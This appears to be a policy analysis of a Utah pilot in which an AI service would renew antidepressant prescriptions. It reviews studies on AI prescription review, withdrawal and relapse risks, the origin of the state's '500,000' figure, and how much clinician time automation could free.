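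With the AI's help, the pharmacists got worse at spotting wrong doses, falling from 52% to 43%. An outdated citalopram dose in a patient over 60 is this kind of error. The typical patient had 13 medication orders, so the cases were much more complicated than most of Legion's will be. The AI tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also several generations old.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. The researchers used Qwen3-14B, a small open model that ran on a Chinese hospital's own server. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past outpatient prescriptions, and the researchers compared reviews of each prescription done with and without the AI. Senior pharmacists had independently found 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

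| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 82.6% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (out of 62) | 34 | 61 | 62 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged (out of 151) | 9 | 5 | 15 |

The AI also cut the pharmacists' average review time from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. Ordinary software used each drug's code to find its official package insert, then added the relevant text to the model's instructions. This reduced the share of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. Legion could easily do the same for a list of about 15 drugs.

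But the sample happened to contain no significant drug interactions and no drugs that were unsafe for the particular patient, which are the main physical dangers with Legion's drugs. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, a mistake that Legion's AI could miss if it has only a photo of the pill bottle. The study also used existing hospital records, so the AI never had to get information from a patient.

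### AI support in working clinics

Finding errors in old prescriptions doesn't prove that patients will be better off. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice helps patients, using a randomized trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. About half of them had GPT-4o, which read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

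Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result slightly favored the AI but was still compatible with no effect. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly, but the AI did not clearly change whether patients got the right antibiotics or malaria drugs.

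The clinicians may have missed some of the benefit by ignoring good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert. They considered its advice mostly or definitely safe in 92% and unsafe to some degree in 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the cases, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow it unjustified.

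This result supports both sides of the argument over Legion's later stages. If an AI acts on its own, clinicians can't ignore its good advice or stop the 4% that is bad. Renewals are simpler than most of the problems these clinics saw, so the share of bad advice could be much lower for Legion.

The trial can't show how safe such a system is. The patients never used the AI themselves, and most had infections or other short-term illnesses. Two weeks would also be too short to detect many relapses of depression. The trial had six deaths and 27 hospitalizations, and the researchers report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

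### Renewals without generative AI

Clinics already have other ways to save doctors' time on renewals. *Physicians’ Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* describes a common one, based on interviews with doctors in two hospital systems. Patients send requests online, and staff check the medication list and recent lab results. The doctor then sees the request alongside the clinic's refill protocol and the patient's record. One doctor said approving five prescriptions takes a single click if staff have prepared them properly.

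MedStar Health, a US hospital and clinic group, has nurse practitioners who work remotely handle prescription requests. A doctor interviewed for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* called the program "a life changer". The nurse practitioners approve requests and also notice when a patient hasn't had an appointment for a year and a half or has poorly controlled blood pressure. They pass questionable requests and those for controlled substances to the doctor, much as Legion's AI is supposed to do.

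Both studies asked doctors about their workload but did not measure whether patients were safer. The doctors may like these systems partly because they no longer see the difficult cases. A one-click approval can also mean that nobody has thought much about the prescription.

Doctors may not spend long on renewals. In *Time optimization in primary care* (2023), Leite-Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues timed 100 renewals by eight Portuguese doctors, which took just under two minutes on average. At that speed, an AI would save a doctor less than eight minutes a year on a patient who renews every three months. American doctors may take longer, especially if they have to search for records.

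There is little research on how carefully doctors review renewal requests. Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, a study of Finnish health centers, where most medicine use depends on renewed prescriptions. Without better data on ordinary renewals, nobody can say how safe an AI would have to be to match them.

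Simple software that follows fixed rules is another alternative. Ong and colleagues cite an analysis of 68 trials in which such systems improved doctors' prescribing by an average of 4.4%. The systems also produce so many irrelevant warnings that doctors in some places ignore up to 95% of them.

Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics, used a rule-based system before it adopted a language model. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the rules did not work well across the variety of situations that its clinicians faced. Legion's task is much narrower. Patients could answer questions about pregnancy, other medicines, sleep and suicidal thoughts on an online form, and fixed rules could send any worrying answer to a nurse.

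A language model would be more useful when a patient doesn't understand a question or writes an answer that doesn't fit the form. Legion needs to show that this flexibility helps its service catch more problems than a form and a nurse would. None of these studies makes that comparison for renewals.

### No direct test yet

No published experiment appears to test an AI that renews antidepressants for real patients. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) tested how well a specialized model answers questions about escitalopram, one of the drugs on Legion's list, but not how well it decides whether someone should keep taking the drug. Doctronic's published results from Utah don't report antidepressants separately and include no comparison group. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the real-world safety and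 effectiveness of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence".

Researchers could run such an experiment without letting the AI renew any prescriptions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 primary care patients talked to Google's AMIE system under human supervision before their appointments. In a similar study at Legion's Texas clinic, Legion's AI could interview patients who already had a check-up booked and record whether it would renew their prescription. The psychiatric clinician would then see each patient without knowing the AI's answer.

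The researchers could count how often the AI would have renewed a drug that the clinician decided to change or stop, and record which facts the AI had missed. They would need to recruit enough older patients, because the volunteers in the AMIE study were younger than the clinic's usual patients. Older people are more likely to take several medicines, so a study with few of them could make the AI look safer than it is.

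## Clinical studies on missed doses, long-term use and access

AI renewals would do little good if late renewals rarely harmed anyone, even if the AI screened every patient perfectly. Studies of people who stop taking antidepressants, together with Utah's workforce data, allow a rough estimate of how many relapses faster renewals could prevent and how much clinician time they could free.

### How often people run out

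In *Self-reported reasons for reducing or stopping antidepressant medications in primary care*, Coe, Gunn and colleagues (2023) analyzed yearly telephone interviews with 307 people in Australia who took an SSRI or SNRI during a study from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 179 had cut down or stopped at some point, most often because they felt well (74 people) or had side effects (61). Twenty-four said they had run out before filling a new prescription, and five said they couldn't reach their prescriber when they needed to.

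About 8% of users reported running out of medication at least once in up to ten years, and fewer than 2% reported the problem that Legion's AI would solve most directly. One participant, who ran out in several years, sometimes for three days, mentioned the 10-kilometer trip into town, which a faster renewal would not have shortened.

The true numbers are probably higher. The interviewers asked people why they had stopped, so they may have missed short gaps that people didn't think of as stopping. Australia also has universal health insurance, whereas someone in Utah who loses their job can lose their insurance and their psychiatrist too.

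*What Are the Drug-Related Problems Still Faced by Patients in Daily Life?*, a study of all kinds of medicines, found that 22% of the problems recorded at the pharmacy counter involved patients not getting their drug. Late renewals are only one cause, since that category also includes patients who forgot to collect their drug and drugs that were out of stock. Utah could use pharmacy records to count how many antidepressant users go a week without pills because their refills ran out, but no such count appears to be public.

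### Withdrawal symptoms

Stopping an antidepressant can cause nausea, dizziness, insomnia, anxiety and flu-like symptoms, but researchers disagree about how often. In a 2019 review, Davies and Read estimated that 56% of people who stop have symptoms, and reported that nearly half of those affected called them severe. In a larger meta-analysis in 2024, Henssler and colleagues estimated that 31% have symptoms and about 3% have severe ones. They also found that 17% of people who stopped taking a placebo reported similar symptoms, which suggests that the drug itself causes symptoms in about 15% of people who stop taking it.

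*Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, a reanalysis of the same data by Moncrieff and colleagues, challenged the lower figures. They mainly objected that many people in the trials had taken the drug for only a few weeks or months, which may make withdrawal less likely. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) replied in *Double counting, double standards* that the reanalysis left out 97% of the patients and ignored the placebo results.

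Estimates of how many people have withdrawal symptoms also depend on how researchers collect the data. According to *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*, a review of the evidence, about 55% of people report symptoms in surveys and in studies where they know they have stopped the medication, compared with 30% in double-blind trials, where they don't know. People who expect withdrawal may notice more symptoms, and surveys tend to attract people who had a bad experience.

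The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a treatment guideline, says up to 50% of people who have taken antidepressants for a long time have withdrawal symptoms when they stop. It says the symptoms usually start within a few days, are mild to moderate and pass within a few weeks, although some people have them for months. There is little evidence on how common these long cases are. Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, found only seven studies that met their criteria for symptoms lasting at least six weeks.

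Most of this research follows people who meant to stop, many of whom reduced the dose gradually. A patient whose renewal is late stops suddenly, which makes withdrawal symptoms more likely, but usually starts again soon, which should relieve them. The risk also varies greatly among the drugs on Legion's list. According to CANMAT, symptoms come on faster and are more common or severe after stopping venlafaxine or paroxetine. Fluoxetine stays in the body for weeks, so a patient who misses a few days may not notice. If Legion or the state wanted to measure this benefit, they would do best to start with patients on venlafaxine or paroxetine.

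### The ANTLER trial

Depression can also return when someone stops treatment. The best evidence for patients like Legion's comes from ANTLER, a British trial whose main results Lewis and colleagues published in 2021. The researchers recruited 478 patients from 150 general practices around London, Bristol, Southampton and York, all of whom felt well enough to consider stopping their antidepressants. According to the trial's plan, *A randomised controlled trial assessing the use of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine*, participants were aged 18 to 74, had experienced at least two episodes of depression and had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months.

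The patients were taking citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine or mirtazapine, all of which are on Legion's list. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to continue their medication. For the other half, they gradually replaced it with identical-looking placebo pills, so that most were taking only placebo after eight weeks. Neither the patients nor the researchers who assessed them knew who was in which group. Interviews over the following year showed whether and when each person relapsed.

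Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued, so about six people had to stay on the drug for a year to prevent one relapse. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* gives the same number from a recent meta-analysis, although relapse was less common in the trials it reviews, at about 40% after stopping and 20% with continued treatment.

Some of the extra relapses may have been withdrawal, which can also cause low mood, anxiety and poor sleep. ANTLER's two-month taper should have reduced this problem, but patients in many older trials stopped the drug much faster, so those trials may overstate how well it prevents relapse.

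These results give a rough upper limit on how many relapses faster renewals could prevent. If all 24 Australians who ran out had stopped for good, and each had faced the extra 17 percentage points of risk found in ANTLER, there would have been about four additional relapses among 307 users, or 13 per 1,000, over up to a decade. Counting only the five who couldn't reach their prescriber gives about three per 1,000. The real effect of a short gap on each person should be much smaller, because nearly all of those who ran out started again. But if gaps are several times more common in Utah than they were in the Australian interviews, the total could still matter.

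### Why the same data support both supply and review

If continuing the drug never causes a relapse, ANTLER's results imply that out of 100 patients, about 17 need the drug to stay well for the year, 44 would stay well without it, and 39 would relapse even if they took it.

A late renewal could do lasting harm to the first 17, which is the argument for a steady supply. The other 83 need more than a refill. A clinician might suggest a lower dose or a plan for stopping to the 44, and the 39 will need a different dose, another drug or therapy. Nobody can reliably tell these patients apart in advance, so they all need a dependable supply and someone who periodically checks whether the treatment still makes sense.

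The 39% relapse rate is also a benchmark for Legion's screening. If relapses were spread evenly over the year and patients renewed every three months, about 12% of patients who were well at one renewal would relapse before the next, or about 30 people in the first 250 requests. Legion's patients may relapse less often, since some will have had only one episode of depression. But if the AI reported worsening symptoms in only two or three of those requests, the state would have good reason to look for relapses it had missed.

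### Tapering with support

Newer studies suggest that more people can stop safely if they get help. In the REDUCE trial, Kendrick and colleagues (2024) studied 330 patients in British general practices who had taken antidepressants for a long time and were at low risk of relapse. All had a review with their family practitioner, and one group also got online advice and phone calls from a psychologist. After six months, 46% of that group had stopped, compared with 42% of those who had only the review. The group with extra support also had slightly fewer depressive symptoms.

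The two groups stopped the drug at similar rates, so the extra support may not have been what helped people stop. A review in which a doctor suggests stopping may be enough for many patients, but the trial had no group without a review, and its patients had volunteered to try stopping.

Zaccoletti and colleagues (2025) reviewed 76 randomized trials with more than 17,000 participants in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. People who tapered their medication over more than four weeks and also had psychological support relapsed at about the same rate as people who stayed on their usual dose. Both groups relapsed less often than people who stopped abruptly or tapered quickly. The trials followed people for less than a year on average, so the review cannot show what happens later. Few trials tested slow tapering combined with support, so that result is less certain than the total number of participants suggests.

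The alternative to renewing a prescription is therefore often a plan that takes months and involves a person. Legion's AI cannot start such a plan. It could also disrupt a taper under a doctor's care by renewing the old, higher dose if the patient didn't mention the reduction.

### Years on the same drug

Almost a fifth of people in Britain and the United States take an antidepressant each year, according to *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*. Half of the British users have taken one for more than a year, and almost half of the American users for more than five years. Many of these people are the kind of patient that Legion's rules allow it to serve.

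Long-term use can be right for someone with repeated episodes of depression. But Coe and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 50% of users may be continuing without any clinical benefit. They report that guidelines in Britain, Australia and New Zealand now suggest considering a gradual reduction about six months after recovery. This evidence supports Kious's worry about over-treatment, though it describes care that people already get from doctors.

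Ordinary care seems to include little review. *Management of treatment-resistant depression in primary care* reports on interviews with British patients whose depression had not responded well to treatment, a group that would seem to need the most attention. Many had taken antidepressants for years and described little active monitoring. In Portugal, where doctors renew long-term prescriptions without speaking to the patient, Leite-Costa and colleagues found that patients using this service get an average of 2.4 such renewals each in addition to their appointments, though most of these were for physical conditions.

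Doctors also seldom bring up stopping. Of the 307 Australian users, 30 said a clinician had advised them to cut down or stop, and six people had raised the subject themselves. In a British survey cited by Coe and colleagues, 9% of people who had reduced or stopped did so on a doctor's advice. Most patients who stop seem to make the decision alone, sometimes without telling anyone. One Australian participant had gone from a pill every night to "maybe one a week". A renewal check would miss such a change unless it included a question about how the patient was actually taking the drug.

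No published figure shows how often American antidepressant users have a proper review of whether they still need the drug, so nobody can say whether the pilot's required visits would give patients more review than they get now. Utah could find out by sampling medical records from a few clinics before the service opens and counting how often a doctor changed, reduced or deliberately continued the drug in the past two years.

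### Where "up to 500,000" comes from

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives no source for its claim that provider shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. The number very likely comes from the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review, which is in the same department and reviews the state's licensing rules. Its slides for legislators, *Periodic Review Behavioral Health* (2023), contain an estimate of 514,726 people and the calculation behind it. The lower estimate uses the number of people who said they needed care and didn't get it.

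| Group | Diagnosable condition, no treatment | Felt they needed care, didn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, mental health | 300,698 | 172,000 |
| Adults, alcohol or drug use | 135,000 | 5,805 |
| Children, mental health | 68,028 | 27,267 |
| Children, alcohol or drug use | 11,000 | 473 |
| Total | 514,726 | 205,545 |

The figures come from national surveys in 2018–2019 for adults and 2020–2021 for children. They double-count people who have both a mental illness and a drug or alcohol problem. After adjusting for this and for population growth, the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review got about 467,000 for the higher estimate and 187,000 for the lower one. The office's full report, *2023 Periodic Review Behavioral Health* (2024), warns that the higher estimate may overstate how much care people would use, because many recover on their own.

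Even the lower estimate describes a serious problem, but mostly not the one Legion addresses. More than a quarter of the 514,726 people have an untreated alcohol or drug problem, which antidepressant renewals do not treat. About 15% are children. That leaves roughly 300,000 adults with an untreated mental illness, and most of them also fall outside the group Legion serves because of how the survey defines treatment.

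SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the adult survey, counts prescription medication for mental health as treatment. Its 2012 tables used that definition, and The Nation's Health reported 2023 results that still included medication. Someone who took sertraline at any time in the past year therefore counts as treated, so the state's headline figure of 300,000 leaves out nearly everyone with the existing prescription that Legion requires.

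A person whose prescription lapsed more than a year ago would count as untreated, but probably couldn't prove a current prescription to Legion. The lower estimate may also include people who take a drug but can't find a therapist. They could renew the drug through the AI, but would still need a therapist. It seems that fewer than one in ten of the 500,000 could use Legion's service.

Legion's customers will come from people already in treatment, so this group is a better measure of the possible market. The licensing office cites a 2022 survey in which 29% of adults in Utah had taken medication for their mental health in the past month, compared with 23% nationally. That 29% would be about 650,000 people. Many of them take drugs that Legion can't renew, and most probably get their renewals without trouble.

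### What kind of shortage Utah has

The state's statement links the 500,000 figure to the official shortages of mental health providers in most of Utah's counties, but the figure comes from surveys about treatment. KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* lists 62 official shortages in Utah at the end of 2025, covering about 2.66 million people, or roughly three-quarters of the population.

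The federal government generally declares a shortage where there are at least 30,000 people for each psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high. In July 2026, Utah had enough providers to meet 48% of the need by this standard and needed 97 more to end its shortages, according to Becker's Behavioral Health (2026). Six months earlier, it had met 51% and needed 81 more. Utah's rate is the fourth highest among states with figures, and the national rate is about 27%. The measure often leaves out psychiatric nurse practitioners, who can prescribe every drug on Legion's list, so it may understate access to prescribers.

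The state's other figures describe a shortage of therapists and support workers. An audit for the Utah Legislature cites a need for about 8,000 more behavioral health professionals. The licensing office's slides give the same total, but only about 1,000 of these would be advanced specialists, a group that includes psychologists as well as psychiatrists and psychiatric nurses. The Utah Health Workforce Information Center's *Behavioral Health Workforce Survey Data Report* (2026) projects that by 2028 the state will lack the equivalent of 920 full-time psychologists and 180 counselors.

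Utah providers told the licensing office that patients waited an average of 37 days, compared with a federal guideline of ten, and 64 days for a psychologist. The office's review did not cover psychiatrists. In January 2024, officials used the findings to argue for easier licensing of therapists, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns are struggling to get mental health care* (2024). That proposal fits the evidence better than automated renewals do, because it would add therapists who can treat new patients.

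### How much time automation could free

Estimates of how long a renewal takes vary widely. Leite-Costa and colleagues timed Portuguese doctors at just under two minutes per renewal. *Pharmacist joint-working with general practices* estimated that pharmacists in Sheffield, England, saved doctors about 1,836 hours by reviewing 11,119 patients' notes, or about ten minutes per review. Those reviews often involved more than a renewal and were not timed with a stopwatch.

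American doctors may be closer to the low end. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* cites a 2012 study in which primary care doctors spent 49 minutes a day on about 56 electronic alerts, or less than a minute on each. Only some of these were renewal requests, which probably take longer than a routine notice.

A range of two to ten minutes is enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that Legion's AI has passed both early review stages and now receives 3,000 requests a year:

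1. If the AI escalates 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, clinicians handle 840 of them and the AI approves 2,160.
2. If clinicians check a random 10% of those approvals, 1,944 renewals need no clinician.
3. At two minutes each, this frees 65 hours a year. At ten minutes, it frees 324 hours.

A full-time clinician works about 1,800 hours a year, so the AI would free between 4% and 18% of one clinician's time. Utah needs 97 more providers to end its official shortages, and the higher figure would cover less than 0.2% of that gap. Legion would need roughly 17,000 to 83,000 requests a year to free the time of one full-time clinician.

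Extra visits could cancel out the time saved. If each patient takes one drug and renews it every three months, 3,000 requests come from 750 people. If a quarter of them needed one extra half-hour appointment a year to meet the pilot's rules, those appointments would take about 94 hours, more than the lower estimate of the time saved.

The time saved would also be hard to use. If the 750 patients had 500 different prescribers, each prescriber would gain between 8 and 39 minutes a year, which is too little to schedule one new patient. Many of those prescribers would be family doctors, who write most psychiatric prescriptions in the United States, so the time might not go to mental health care. A large clinic that sent all its renewals through one AI could save enough time to open new appointments, but Legion plans to sell its service to individual patients.

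### Who would gain and who is left out

Stable patients who lose their prescriber are likely to benefit most where clinicians are scarce. Someone in Morgan County, which has one behavioral health provider for every 4,220 residents, might otherwise wait weeks when their doctor retires. People on venlafaxine or paroxetine would benefit most from avoiding a gap in medication. All patients would still need internet access, $19 a month if Legion keeps its April price, and a clinician for the required check-ins.

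The rules leave out many people with greater needs. The licensing office estimates that 141,000 adults in Utah have a serious mental illness, and many of them take antipsychotics or lithium, which the AI cannot renew. The service also excludes people who have just left a psychiatric hospital, although their treatment is especially easy to interrupt. A treatment company executive told Axios that clients who sought further care ended up on a 60-person waitlist (*Winter blues intensifying Utah's mental health care shortage*, 2025). Excluding these patients is sensible, but the pilot does not shorten their wait.

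A chatbot might reach people whom the current system serves badly because of language. More than 15% of Utah's residents speak a language other than English at home, but only 11% of the clinicians in the licensing office's survey offered services in another language. A Spanish speaker might describe side effects more fully to a chatbot in Spanish than in a hurried phone call in English. Legion has not said which languages its service will support, and it would need to test whether the AI recognizes suicidal thoughts and mania in each language.
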